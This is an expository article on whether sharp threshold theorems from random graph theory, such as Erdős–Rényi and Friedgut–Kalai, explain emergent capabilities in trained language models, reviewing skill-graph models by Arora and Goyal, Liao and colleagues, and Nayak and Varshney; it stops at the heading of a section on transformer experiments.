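# Whether sharp threshold theorems apply to the capabilities of trained neural networks

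## Sharp threshold theorems and the assumptions they need

Sharp threshold theorems are results in probability theory about large systems with many random parts. They prove that certain properties of these systems go from almost impossible to almost certain over a small range of one continuous input, such as the chance that any two points in a network are linked. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi found the first examples around 1960 in random graphs, which are networks whose links appear by chance. From the 1980s on, other mathematicians replaced their case-by-case calculations with general conditions.

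Sharp threshold theorems are now also used in arguments about artificial intelligence. Several researchers have modelled a language model's skills as points in a random graph. If skills link up as models grow, and do so at a sharp threshold, then one model might lack a capability that a slightly larger one has. (Here and below, a capability is a task that a trained model can do reliably, judged by a stated test.) Nobody disputes the mathematics, but whether it describes trained networks is an open question, and answering it requires knowing exactly what each theorem assumes.

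### Random graphs and thresholds

The simplest example of a sharp threshold, discussed by Perkins (2024) in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*, involves tossing N coins that each land heads with probability p. The chance that at least a third of them land heads jumps from near 0 to near 1 as p passes 1/3, over an interval whose length shrinks like 1/√N. With 900 coins, the chance is 5% at about p = 0.307 and 95% at about p = 0.359. With 90,000 coins, the same rise occurs between 0.331 and 0.336.

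A random graph G(n,p) has n points, and each pair is joined by a link, or edge, with probability p, independently of all the other pairs. This is like tossing a coin for each pair, with probability p of heads, and joining the pair if the coin lands heads. A graph on 1,000 points has 499,500 such coins. Below, "component" means one coin, whatever the coin stands for.

A property of the graph is monotone if adding edges never destroys it. Containing a triangle (three points, all joined to one another) is monotone, and so is being connected, meaning that a path of edges leads from every point to every other. Having an odd number of edges is not monotone, since adding one edge makes the number even. A property is non-trivial if some graphs have it and others lack it. The probability of a non-trivial monotone property increases from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. The remaining questions are at which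 values of p most of the increase happens and how fast it is.

The threshold window is the range of p over which the probability goes from 5% to 95%. Erdős and Rényi compared the width of this window with its location. As the system grows, the ratio of width to location tends to zero if the threshold is sharp and stays fixed if it is coarse. They used a ratio because most interesting graph properties appear at values of p that fall towards zero as n rises. For example, a window 0.001 wide is only 0.2% of its location at p = 0.5, but twice its location at p = 0.0005.

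In *Threshold functions*, Bollobás and Thomason (1987) proved the first general theorem, that every non-trivial monotone property of random subsets of a set has a threshold. This means there is a value of p, depending on n, such that the probability that the property holds tends to 1 when p is larger than that value by a factor that grows without limit, and to 0 when p is smaller by such a factor. The theorem requires very little, since the set need not be the edges of a graph and the property need not have any symmetry.

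The conclusion is also weaker than the word "threshold" suggests. Perkins gives a short modern proof that takes the union of independent copies of the random structure. If one copy has the property with probability 5%, the union of 59 copies has it with probability at least 1 − 0.95^59, which is just over 95%. So multiplying p by 59 is always enough to raise the probability from 5% to 95%. A few properties need almost that much. For example, the probability that a large graph has at least one edge rises from 5% to 95% only when p grows by a factor of about 58. Because a threshold in the sense of Bollobás and Thomason can be this gradual, the fact that every monotone property has one gives almost no support to an argument about abrupt change.

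### Triangles and connectivity

Two properties of G(n,p) show how far apart thresholds can be, and both allow an exact calculation in the limit of large n.

Start with triangles, and write p = c/n, so that c is roughly the average number of edges at each point. There are about n³/6 triples of points, and each forms a triangle with probability p³, so the expected number of triangles is about c³/6. As n grows, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution (the standard law for counts of rare events) with that mean, as Perkins notes. The probability of at least one triangle is therefore about

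1 − exp(−c³/6).

This equals 5% at c = 0.675 and 95% at c = 2.62. The second value of c is 3.9 times the first, and the formula does not depend on n.

For connectivity the natural way to write the input is p = (ln n + c)/n. What keeps a graph at this density from being connected is, almost always, a point with no edges at all. The expected number of these isolated points is about e^(−c), their number again follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that none remain is exp(−e^(−c)). Erdős and Rényi showed that, if one adds edges one at a time, the edge that reaches the last isolated point nearly always connects the whole graph as well. The probability of connectivity thus has the same limit, which Alon, in *Discrete Mathematics*, states directly:

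exp(−e^(−c)).

It equals 5% at c = −1.10 and 95% at c = 2.97. These values of c also do not depend on n, but here they are added to ln n, which grows with n. The table uses the limiting formulas as if they were exact at each size.

| Property | Points | Expected edges at 5% | Expected edges at 95% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a triangle | 1,000 | 340 | 1,310 | 3.9 |
| Contains a triangle | 1,000,000 | 338,000 | 1,310,000 | 3.9 |
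| Is connected | 1,000 | 2,900 | 4,930 | 1.70 |
| Is connected | 1,000,000 | 6,360,000 | 8,390,000 | 1.32 |

Containing a triangle has a coarse threshold. Connectivity has a sharp one, and the ratio of the upper end of its window to the lower end tends to 1, though slowly. In absolute terms, connectivity has the wider window, 4.07/n against 1.94/n for the triangle. Its threshold is sharp only because the window shrinks faster than the threshold's location, which is near (ln n)/n.

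### What makes a threshold sharp

In the 1990s mathematicians found general reasons for the difference. Friedgut and Kalai (1996), in *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold*, proved a conjecture of Nathan Linial by assuming symmetry as well as monotonicity. A property is symmetric in this sense (technically, transitive) if, for any two components, some rearrangement moves the first to the place of the second and leaves the property unchanged. Graph properties qualify automatically, because relabelling the points can turn any edge into any other without changing whether the graph is connected. For a monotone symmetric property of n independent components, all switched on with the same probability p, the window is at most C/log n wide, where C depends only on the two percentages that mark the ends of the window. Rossignol (2005), in *Threshold for monotone symmetric properties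 through a logarithmic Sobolev inequality*, later found the best constant for very large n.

Each assumption serves a different purpose in the proof. The central concept is a component's influence, the probability that switching the component on or off changes whether the property holds.

1. A lemma that Margulis and Russo found independently equates the slope of the probability curve with the sum of all the influences. This step needs independent components. It also needs monotonicity, since otherwise some switches would push the probability down and cancel others.
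2. A theorem of Bourgain, Kahn, Kalai, Katznelson and Linial from 1992 guarantees that at least one component has a fairly large influence. If the property currently has probability μ, that influence is at least a constant times μ(1 − μ)(log n)/n.
3. Symmetry makes all the influences equal. So all n of them are that large, and the slope is at least a constant times μ(1 − μ) log n.
4. It follows that the logarithm of the odds, μ/(1 − μ), rises at a rate of at least a constant times log n. Going from 5% to 95% means raising that logarithm by 5.9, which takes a stretch of p no longer than a constant divided by log n. Only when n is large is that short.

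Without symmetry, the argument fails at the third step. For the property "component number 7 is on", that component has influence 1 and all the others have influence 0. The probability of the property is p, so p must rise from 0.05 to 0.95 for the probability to do the same, at any n. A property decided by a small fixed set of components is called a junta, and here the set has one member.

Bourgain and Kalai improved the bound for graph properties by using the particular symmetries of graphs. Alon reports that they narrowed the window to nearly 1/(log n)², and that the power 2 is the best possible because the property of containing a clique (a set of points all joined to each other) of about 2 log₂ n points attains it.

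Containing a triangle is a monotone and symmetric property, yet its threshold is coarse. This does not contradict the 1996 paper, because its title uses "sharp" for windows that are narrow in absolute p, and the triangle's window of 1.94/n is narrow in that sense. But the bound of C/log n is far wider than the entire range of p that produces sparse graphs, so it cannot distinguish the triangle from connectivity.

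Friedgut's 1999 paper *Sharp Thresholds of Graph properties, and the k-sat Problem* gave a criterion for sharpness in the relative sense. If a monotone graph property has a coarse threshold, then the property is nearly the same as "contains a graph from this list", for some list of graphs of bounded size. Properties with coarse thresholds are therefore nearly local, because a small subgraph is usually enough to show that a graph has the property. Alon's example of a property with a coarse threshold is containing five separate triangles. His example of one with a sharp threshold is needing more than ten colours to colour the points so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Friedgut also showed that a coarse threshold can occur only where the critical p is a rational power of n. The critical p for containing a triangle is n^(−1), which is a rational power of n, but for connectivity it is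 (ln n)/n, which is not, so the connectivity threshold can be shown to be sharp without computing any limit.

Pivotal edges, those whose removal would destroy the property, help explain why local properties climb slowly. Another form of the Margulis–Russo lemma equates p times the slope with the average number of pivotal edges, so more of them make the climb steeper relative to p. A graph that contains a triangle has at most three, whatever its size. A connected graph near the threshold has many, because every point with only one edge makes that edge pivotal. At c = 0 there are about ln n such points, or roughly 7 in a graph of 1,000 points and 14 in a graph of a million.

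Friedgut, Kahn and Shikhelman (2018), in *Thresholds and expectation-thresholds of monotone properties with small minterms*, turned this into a converse that needs no symmetry. Suppose that every minimal set of components sufficient for the property has at most k members. Then the property's probability divided by p^k never increases as p rises. Raising the probability from 5% to 95%, a factor of 19, therefore requires multiplying p by at least the k-th root of 19. That is 2.67 for k = 3 (the triangle's actual figure is 3.9) and 1.03 for k = 100. So a property whose minimal sufficient sets are all small never has a sharp threshold, but this result doesn't settle whether a property that needs a hundred components together has one.

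Two results extend the 1999 criterion beyond graphs. In an appendix to Friedgut's paper, Jean Bourgain dropped the symmetry assumption and proved a somewhat weaker conclusion. He showed that if the total influence is small, there is a small set of components such that switching them all on noticeably raises the probability of the property. Hamed Hatami's *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences* (2010) then generalised both Friedgut's result and Bourgain's by showing that a property with small total influence is close to a "pseudo-junta". *Sensitivity Lower Bounds via Locally Testable Codes* (2026) describes pseudo-juntas as juntas whose relevant components may vary with the input in a structured way.

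Hatami's theorem for general p bounds the size of the pseudo-junta, but the bound is very large. It is e^(10^10 · I²/ε²), where I is the total influence, rounded up, and ε is the share of cases in which the approximation may err. With I = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is e^(10^12), a number with more than 400 billion digits. The bound does not depend on n, which is enough for a theorem about limits, but no physical system has that many parts.

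A proof that a threshold is sharp also does not locate it. For the colouring property with three colours instead of ten, elementary arguments place the critical value between p = 1/n and p = 5.42/n, and Perkins describes finding its exact location as the one problem still open from Erdős and Rényi's original paper. He adds that no general principle is yet known for the width of a threshold window beyond the division into sharp and coarse. The width depends on the details of each property.

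### From graphs to trained networks

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts with random parameters, shows the network examples in random order (mostly text, for a language model), and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the network's predictions. The seed is the random choice that fixes both the starting parameters and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different networks. The scale of a training run is its size, which can be measured in parameters, data or compute (the number of arithmetic operations), and the choice of measure matters.

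A scaling law is an empirical formula, usually a power law, that relates a network's average prediction error to its scale, and its curve tends to be smooth. Emergence is the appearance in larger models of a capability that smaller models lacked, with no sign of it in the smaller models' scores. These two ideas are in tension, and threshold theorems are appealing because they offer a mechanism by which a smooth input can produce an abrupt output.

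To use that mechanism, one has to say what in the network plays the part of each object in the theorem.

| In the theorem | What an application has to name |
|---|---|
| Components (possible edges) | Links between skills, links between skills and texts, connections inside the network, or something else |
| The input p | A quantity that rises with scale, with a formula for how it rises |
| The property | One capability, with a test that a network passes or fails |
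| The source of randomness | The seed, or else a random draw of the data or of the tasks |
| What goes to infinity | The number of components, and whether it grows with scale |

The parts of a network are not simply on or off, but this point in the first row is less of a problem than one might expect, because the symmetric theorem has been extended beyond two states. *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (Kalai and Mossel, 2017) extended it to components with any fixed finite number of states, and *Optimal Thresholds for Monotone Non-Boolean Functions* (Lepsveridze and Lin, 2025) improved the bound to the same 1/log n as in the two-state case. Both results still assume independence, symmetry and a version of monotonicity suited to many states.

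The second row is easy to overlook. People training a network don't set p directly. They buy more compute or collect more data, and p, if it exists at all, changes as a result. Suppose the property is connectivity among a million skills, so that p must grow by a factor of 1.32 to cross the threshold window. If p is proportional to compute, this takes 1.32 times the compute. If p grows as the square root of compute, it takes 1.74 times, and if p grows as the tenth root, it takes about 16 times. Few people would call a change spread over a sixteenfold increase in compute a jump. These exponents are only illustrative, but applying the theorems to training requires some formula relating p to compute or data, and the theorems do not provide one.

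The last row involves a similar choice. The theorems vary p at each fixed n, then describe how the width of the threshold window changes as n grows. A larger training run might raise p among a fixed set of skills, enlarge the set, or do both. If the set is fixed, n does not go to infinity, and the window simply has the width for that n.

### Success-rate curves and score curves

What one would have to measure depends on the source of randomness, which is covered in the row on randomness. A threshold theorem describes a probability over a population of cases. If the seed is the source of randomness, the natural counterpart is the success-rate curve. To draw it, one trains many networks at each scale that differ only in their seeds, tests each one for the capability, and plots the share that pass against scale. A sharp threshold would make this curve steeper, relative to its location, as systems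 get larger.

Benchmarks instead produce score curves, which plot the score of one model at each scale, usually as the percentage of questions it answered correctly. Large training runs are so expensive that laboratories seldom repeat one with a new seed just to check the result. Most of the evidence people cite for sudden capabilities therefore consists of score curves, and neither kind of curve determines the shape of the other.

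A property of a random graph can appear suddenly in every run and still have a coarse threshold. Perkins describes a construction in which each pair of points receives a fixed random number between 0 and 1, and an edge joins the pair when the rising p passes that number. In any one run, a monotone property is absent until a particular edge appears and present from then on. Containing a triangle is such a property, and its threshold is coarse because the value of p at which the first triangle appears varies widely between runs. The value at which the graph becomes connected is nearly the same across runs, so the threshold for connectivity is sharp.

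So a sharp threshold is more about agreement between runs than about suddenness within one. If someone trains a single model at each scale and a capability appears between two scales, either kind of threshold could have produced that result. Training many seeds at each scale could tell them apart. If the threshold is sharp, the capability is in one sense more predictable, since results from a few seeds at a given size are a good guide to the others at that size.

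A benchmark's score curve can be misleading about whether the underlying capabilities have sharp thresholds. Suppose each of a benchmark's 1,000 questions requires a different capability with a perfectly sharp threshold, and the thresholds are spread over a thousandfold range of compute. The score would rise gradually, even though it is made up of a thousand jumps. Now suppose a question takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently, scores 11%, while one that does so 95% of the time scores 60%. This score curve is steep even though no random graph is involved and nothing in the model changed abruptly.

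Suppose, then, that somebody has filled in every row of the table and has measured the right curve. Whether a sharp threshold theorem applies still depends on four assumptions, which for a trained network become questions of fact:

- Does each component appear independently of the others and with the same probability, or do networks acquire skills in bundles and in a typical order?
- Once a network of some scale has the capability, do larger ones keep it, or can more scale take it away?
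- Does the capability draw on a great many interchangeable components, or do a few particular ones decide it?
- Is the number of components large enough, at the scales that people actually train, for the window to be narrow?

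## Models that treat skill learning as a random graph

Three papers try to define the components, the input and the property for a language model. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) models texts as random combinations of skills. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) keeps the random texts and adds a rule for how a learner picks up skills from them. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) adds levels of skills with prerequisites, and is the only one of the three to use the random graph G(n,p) directly. All three build a skill graph, in which links connect skills either to the texts that use them or to other skills that a language model can combine them with.

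| | Random texts (2023) | Peeling (2024) | Levels of skills (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | Skills and texts | Skills and texts | Texts, concepts, and skills at several levels |
| Meaning of a link | The text requires the skill | The text requires the skill; later, two learned skills share a text | Two skills occur together often enough in the training texts |
| What is random | The skills each text requires | The skills each text requires | The concepts each text contains |
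| What changes with scale | The share of texts with errors | The number of texts per skill | The numbers of concepts and texts, and through them the link probability |
| Result | Gradual improvement | A jump in the share of skills learned | A giant component of skills |

In all three, the randomness comes from the make-up of the texts, not from the seed, so applying these results to repeated training runs requires an extra step.

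### Errors spread over random texts

Arora and Goyal start with a list of skills, which they don't need to name, and a huge collection of short texts. Each text requires k skills, picked independently at random from the list. They motivate this with Terry Winograd's famous example, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Working out who "they" are requires skill with pronouns, an understanding of "because", and some knowledge of permits and demonstrations. Another text with the same kind of pronoun would require different background knowledge, so it seems reasonable to treat the combinations of skills as random.

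Each text comes with multiple-choice questions, called cloze questions, that measure understanding (for example, "Who feared violence?"). A language model's competence at a skill is its success rate on the questions for a random text that requires the skill. Competence at a pair or larger tuple of skills is defined the same way, using texts that require all of them.

They do not analyse training at all. Instead they assume a scaling law that other researchers had fitted to the Chinchilla family of language models:

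loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The constant 1.61 stands for the unpredictability of language itself. The rest, the excess loss, falls by roughly half when N and D both grow tenfold. A further assumption says that errors on the cloze questions track the excess loss to within a small factor, such as 1.1. Scale therefore fixes how many texts the language model gets wrong, and the theory has to work out which skills the errors fall on.

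Averaging does not rule out the possibility that the language model's errors could all fall on a few skills, because the model has trained on part of the same collection and its errors may follow some pattern in the graph. Arora and Goyal's proof therefore allows any set of error texts. For a given set of texts and a given group of skills, random links make it exponentially unlikely that the group has far more than its proportional share of links to the set. Because texts greatly outnumber skills, this probability stays small even when summed over every possible set and group.

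The condition can be written as

kθ · K(αβ, α) > H(θ).

Here θ is the share of texts with errors, and H(θ) measures how many sets of texts of that size exist. The function K(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)) measures how unlikely it is that a share x of the links lands on a share y of the skills. When the condition holds, at least a share 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ.

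Suppose each text requires eight skills and α = 0.2. If 20% of the texts contain errors (θ = 20%), at least 80% of the skills have an error rate of 56% or less. This bound falls to 31% at θ = 10% and 16% at θ = 5%. It also falls as each text requires more skills. At θ = 10%, the bound is 40% with four skills per text and 24% with sixteen. With two skills per text, the condition guarantees no bound for 80% of the skills.

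The result about combinations of skills comes from joining texts at random in groups of t. A joined text contains an error if any of its parts does, so the share of texts with errors grows at most t-fold. A joined text also requires tk skills, which we can treat as k random t-tuples. If we count each t-tuple as a skill and apply the same condition, a language model with error share θ/t has the same guarantee for t-tuples that one with error share θ has for single skills. With 5% errors and eight skills per text, 80% of single skills have an error rate of at most 16%, 80% of pairs at most 31%, and 80% of groups of four at most 56%.

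A tenfold increase in N and D halves the excess loss, so a model needs one such increase to become as good at pairs of skills as it was at single skills, two for groups of four, and three for groups of eight. Arora and Goyal give the example of 10,000 skills and a language model that is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would then be good at most combinations of eight skills. There are about 10^32 such combinations, so the larger model cannot have seen more than a minute fraction of them in training.

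They describe this as competence on tuples improving almost as fast as competence on single skills. A thousandfold increase in data is certainly small compared with the number of combinations. But the parameters also grow a thousandfold, and training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so reaching the same competence on groups of eight skills as on single skills takes about a million times as much compute.

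Arora and Goyal's theory has no sharp threshold like the one for connectivity in random graphs. Its guarantees start once the error share drops below 1 and tighten steadily from there. Arora and Goyal say that most tasks improve gradually with scale and that "slow emergence" is the more correct term. They use random graph theory to show that errors cannot be concentrated in a small part of the skill list, and their argument doesn't depend on whether the skills are connected. It is therefore a mistake to cite the paper as evidence for sudden capabilities, since its result supports gradual improvement.

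### Skills learned one at a time from texts

Liao and colleagues replaced the assumed scaling law with an explicit learning rule. The number of skills in a text follows a Poisson distribution with mean c, and R is the number of training texts per skill. Their simplest learner can learn a skill from a text only if it already knows every other skill in that text. Learning one skill may leave other texts with only one unfamiliar skill, so the learner goes through the texts repeatedly until it learns nothing new.

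Engineers already use this process, called peeling, to decode low-density parity-check codes. These are error-correcting codes in which a lost symbol can be recovered from any check whose other symbols are all known. Liao and colleagues could therefore use an existing analysis, which holds in the limit of very many skills.

Let q be the share of skills that remain unlearned at the end. A text that contains a given skill can teach it if the learner knows all the other skills in the text, which has probability e^(−cq). On average cR texts contain the skill, and it stays unlearned if none of them can teach it. So

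q = exp(−cR · e^(−cq)).

The learner understands a new text if it knows every skill in it, so the error rate on new texts is 1 − e^(−cq).

If c is below e (about 2.72), the share of skills learned rises smoothly with R. If c is above e, the share jumps, as the table shows for three values of c.

| Skills per text (c) | Texts per skill at the jump (R) | Skills learned, before and after | Error on new texts, before and after |
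|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.04 | 46%, 90% | 80%, 26% |
| 4 | 1.47 | 30%, 99.7% | 94%, 1.2% |
| 5 | 2.46 | 23%, over 99.99% | 98%, 0.002% |

These values of R agree with the thresholds of about 1, 1.5 and 2.5 that Liao and colleagues read off their plots. A learner that can handle two unfamiliar skills in the same text reaches its threshold at a much lower R, about 0.5 for c = 4 and 0.6 for c = 5.

In this model the score itself jumps, and would do so within a single training run, because each skill learned makes more texts usable and learning cascades. This result depends heavily on the all-or-nothing rule, under which the simplest learner learns nothing from a text with two unfamiliar skills. Liao and colleagues name partial learning of skills as one of the gaps between their theory and real language models.

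In the peeling model, monotonicity also depends on what counts as a component. Adding a text can never reduce what the learner ends up knowing, but adding a link between a text and a skill can, because one more unfamiliar skill may make the text useless. This is why the jump comes later as c rises.

After training, Liao and colleagues join two learned skills whenever they occur in the same text, and they ask whether the resulting graph has a giant component. A giant component is a connected cluster that contains a fixed share of all the points, however large the graph, and percolation is the formation of such a cluster as links are added at random. Write ζ = 1 − q for the share of skills learned. A skill occurs in cR texts on average, each of these has c other skills, and the learner knows a share ζ of them. A cluster can keep growing if each skill leads to more than one further skill, so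 the condition is

c²Rζ > 1.

With c = 1, the learner acquires skills smoothly as texts accumulate, but no giant component forms until R is about 1.5. With c = 5, a component containing nearly all the skills forms at about R = 2.5, which is also when the learner masters the individual skills.

The derivation assumes that the learner acquires each skill independently with probability ζ, but in peeling, learning one skill makes it possible to learn others. Liao and colleagues simulated 100 random graphs with 20,000 skills and texts in total. They found that the formula was inaccurate for c = 1 and c = 2, and attributed the error to the independence assumption.

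They also split the skills into basic skills and specialist skills, each of which requires some basic skills first. With an average of three prerequisites and three skills per text, a learner needs more than about one basic text per basic skill and more than about one specialist text per specialist skill. Extra specialist texts do not make up for a shortage of basic ones. When several subjects share texts, their thresholds coincide and the subjects emerge together.

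Liao and colleagues note that this theory does not include the number of parameters, and that it is unclear how a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) learns a skill from a string of tokens. They ran no experiments on a trained network, and suggested starting with a simple programming language that has only a few skills.

### A giant component of skills

Nayak and Varshney wanted a threshold in model size, because people usually define emergence in terms of size. They added a layer of concepts between texts and skills. In their framework, a language model learns concepts from texts by peeling, and the number of concepts it can hold is proportional to its number of parameters. They took the idea of such discrete units from the quantization model of Eric Michaud and colleagues, which they describe as assuming one skill per text.

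With a fixed compute budget, more parameters mean more concepts to learn but fewer texts to learn them from. Using a standard approximation for decoding errors, Nayak and Varshney prove that a language model learns the most concepts when parameters and data grow in proportion. Earlier skill-graph papers had assumed this rule, which matches the results of the Chinchilla experiments. The units in Nayak and Varshney's plotted example are odd because each text has 800,000 tokens, the length of a very long novel, but contains only six concepts on average.

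In Nayak and Varshney's model, skills are arranged in levels. A language model acquires a skill once it has learned at least one of the skill's concepts and has all of the skill's prerequisites from the level below. Two skills at the same level are linked if they have occurred together through enough different pairs of concepts and the language model has the prerequisites of both. Nayak and Varshney assume that composition is transitive, so a language model that can combine skill A with B and B with C can also combine A with C. The language model succeeds at a task that needs m skills when a path of links joins every pair of them.

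Suppose a level has S skills and any two have a link with probability p, so that a skill has about pS links on average (the mean degree). Let γ be the share of skills in the giant component. A skill lies outside the component if none of its links leads there. For each other skill, the chance of a link to it and of its being in the component is pγ, so the chance of no such link is about exp(−pSγ). Therefore

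γ = 1 − exp(−pSγ).

If the mean degree is 1 or less, the only solution is γ = 0. Above 1, there is also a positive solution. A task succeeds whenever all m of its skills are in the giant component, so its accuracy is at least γ^m.

| Mean degree | Share of skills in the giant component (γ) | Accuracy on a five-skill task (γ⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
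| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The onset is abrupt but continuous: γ is exactly zero up to a mean degree of 1, then immediately starts to rise, without a jump. *Asymptotic properties of random monomial ideals* (2026) calls this a continuous phase transition and gives the size of the largest cluster among n points. This cluster grows like the logarithm of n below the threshold, like n^(2/3) at the threshold, and in proportion to n above it. With a million skills, n^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1% of them.

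For a five-skill task, even the onset of improvement is hard to see, and someone who measured only accuracy would place it well after the threshold. When the mean degree is 1.1, almost a fifth of the skills are already in the giant component, but only about one in 6,000 attempts at the task succeeds.

Whether the capability has a sharp threshold depends on the test. If the test is a single task that needs five particular skills, any one random graph either connects all five or doesn't. For large S, γ⁵ is therefore the share of graphs in which the task succeeds, so it corresponds to a success-rate curve. It reaches 5% at a mean degree of 1.45 and 95% at 4.63, which is 3.2 times as high. This ratio doesn't shrink as S grows, so the threshold is coarse, much like the threshold for containing a triangle.

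A benchmark with a great many such tasks, each using its own five random skills, has a sharp threshold if the pass mark is 50%. In a large graph the score is almost always very close to γ⁵, so nearly every graph fails below a mean degree of 2.35 and nearly every graph passes above it, although the score itself rises gradually. The single task lacks the symmetry that the Friedgut–Kalai theorem requires because it depends on five particular skills, while the benchmark treats all skills alike.

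### Steps, slopes and plateaus

In Nayak and Varshney's plot, accuracy on a task from a single level nevertheless rises almost vertically with model size. The giant component alone cannot produce such a steep rise, because the mean degree has to more than triple. Most of the steepness comes from the rule that two skills are linked only after they co-occur a minimum number of times.

The numerical example has 100 levels of 1,000 skills each, and two skills in the middle level must occur together at least about 33 times to be linked. The number of co-occurrences is random, with a mean proportional to the number of texts. To raise the mean degree from 1.45 to 4.63, the chance that a pair reaches 33 must rise from about 0.15% to 0.46%. Leaving prerequisites aside, that takes only about 8% more texts, whereas it would take 3.2 times as many if a single co-occurrence were enough. So the step depends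 mainly on an assumed relation between p and scale, which nobody has measured for language models.

A skill's prerequisites come from the level below. In the same example, a skill at level 64 has six prerequisites, so a link between two such skills requires twelve. If 80% of the skills one level down are in their giant component, the chance of having all twelve is about 7%. Models therefore tend to learn higher-level skills only once the levels below are nearly complete.

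Real tasks presumably draw on skills from several levels. If a share w of a benchmark's questions needs m skills at a given level, those questions contribute w · γ^m to the accuracy, where γ is the value for that level. Nayak and Varshney tried a benchmark whose questions cluster around the middle level and need two to seven skills each, and accuracy rose smoothly. When they spread the questions over three clusters, around levels 20, 60 and 95, accuracy rose in three stages with plateaus in between.

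They conclude from this that a plateau may signal further emergence. That is true in their model if some questions need higher levels. The conclusion is weak for real benchmarks because the mix of levels is a free choice. When each level contributes something close to a step, a suitable mix can reproduce almost any rising curve. A real score that stalls at 80% might also just mean that the other questions have faulty answer keys. The quantization model has no links between skills, yet it also produces a smooth curve by averaging over many separate jumps, so the shape of the curve is little help in distinguishing the two models.

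### What is proven and what is asserted

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, separates proven theorems from proof sketches, empirical laws and open research programmes. The parts of Nayak and Varshney's argument need to be separated in the same way. The equation for γ is an established result about G(n,p). Their formula for the link probability is a lower bound, which they derive by assuming that the three steps from one skill to a concept, from that concept to another, and from there to the second skill are independent.

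Transitivity is a simple but demanding assumption. In a random graph with 1,000 points and a mean degree of 2, a typical path within the giant component has about ten links (ln 1000 divided by ln 2). A language model would therefore have to combine two skills connected only through a chain of nine others. If each link held independently 90% of the time, the whole chain would hold 35% of the time.

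The most important step for applying threshold theorems is Nayak and Varshney's claim that the skill graph "is equivalent to" an Erdős–Rényi random graph, G(n,p), which they state in one sentence without proof. Calculating the probability of one link does not establish this, because G(n,p) also requires the links to be independent. Their construction makes independence doubtful, because a text that contains concepts from three skills counts towards all three links between them, and a skill without its prerequisites loses all its links at once.

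The second kind of dependence can greatly change the accuracy. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 skills have their prerequisites, and that any two of those 500 have a link with probability 2%. Averaged over all pairs of skills, the link probability is 0.5%, so the mean degree is 5. For that mean degree, the equation gives γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 97% on a five-skill task. But the other 500 skills have no links, so the giant component can contain at most half of the skills, and the accuracy is about 3%.

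This is a gap in the derivation, and it would remain even if the links in trained networks were nearly independent. It may be possible to close the gap, since random graphs with missing points also have giant components, but the threshold and the accuracy would change.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) extended the model with levels to inference, when a trained language model answers questions. They treat a chain of reasoning as a walk over the skill graph. Each step has some probability of landing on the next skill the task needs. If it does, the language model has a separate probability of applying that skill successfully.

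If those probabilities are 50% and 80%, each step makes progress 40% of the time. A task that needs five skills in order then succeeds 1% of the time with a budget of five steps, 56% with twelve and 95% with twenty. Accuracy can therefore rise from 1% to 95% with no further training, and a plot of scores against training compute will depend on how many steps the test allowed. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues let the walk move between any two relevant skills so that they could derive closed formulas for it, which means percolation plays no part in that stage. They support the theory by comparing the shapes of its curves with published ones, which is a weak test for the reason already given.

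*Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible* (Blum, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transition occurs in a related model. The model is a random graph whose points are things in the world and whose links are facts, such as that Alice likes pizza and that pizza is Italian food. A language model stores a random part of this graph. To answer a question, it must find a path between two points, and it can look up missing facts one query at a time.

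If the known facts form only small clusters, the number of queries needed to find a path grows at least as fast as √n, which is on the order of 1,000 for a million points. Once they form a giant component, the expected number of queries no longer grows with n. Blum and colleagues define their graph as G(n,p), so they do not need to argue that it is equivalent. They call the model a significant simplification.

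The number of queries needed changes less abruptly than the theorem may suggest. A query returns a random true neighbour of a point, and that neighbour lies in the giant component with probability about γ. Reaching the component from a point outside it therefore takes roughly 1/γ queries, or nearly six at a mean degree of 1.1 and little more than one at a mean degree of 2.

Blum and colleagues also give an example in which density does not help. The facts form two large stars, each with a central point joined to all the others in its half, and one hidden link connects two random outer points, one from each star. A language model that knows every fact except that link still needs a number of queries proportional to n to find it. How much a language model knows determines what it can work out only if the missing facts are missing at random.

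*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained sequence models on random walks over an Erdős–Rényi random graph with 8,192 points and 53,292 edges. The prediction error followed a smooth scaling law, even though the data contained no power laws. Learning can therefore be smooth even when the data has random-graph structure. However, the experiment does not test the percolation models, because the graph stayed the same throughout and its mean degree of 13 was above both relevant thresholds. A giant component appears when the mean degree exceeds 1, and a random graph of that size becomes connected at about 9.

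## Experiments on transformers: percolation and success rates across training runs

Two studies of trained transformers bear directly on these random-graph models. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on an artificial language for which percolation theory predicts when one capability should appear. In *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks of the same size with different seeds, which is necessary to plot a success-rate curve.

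### An artificial language made of random links

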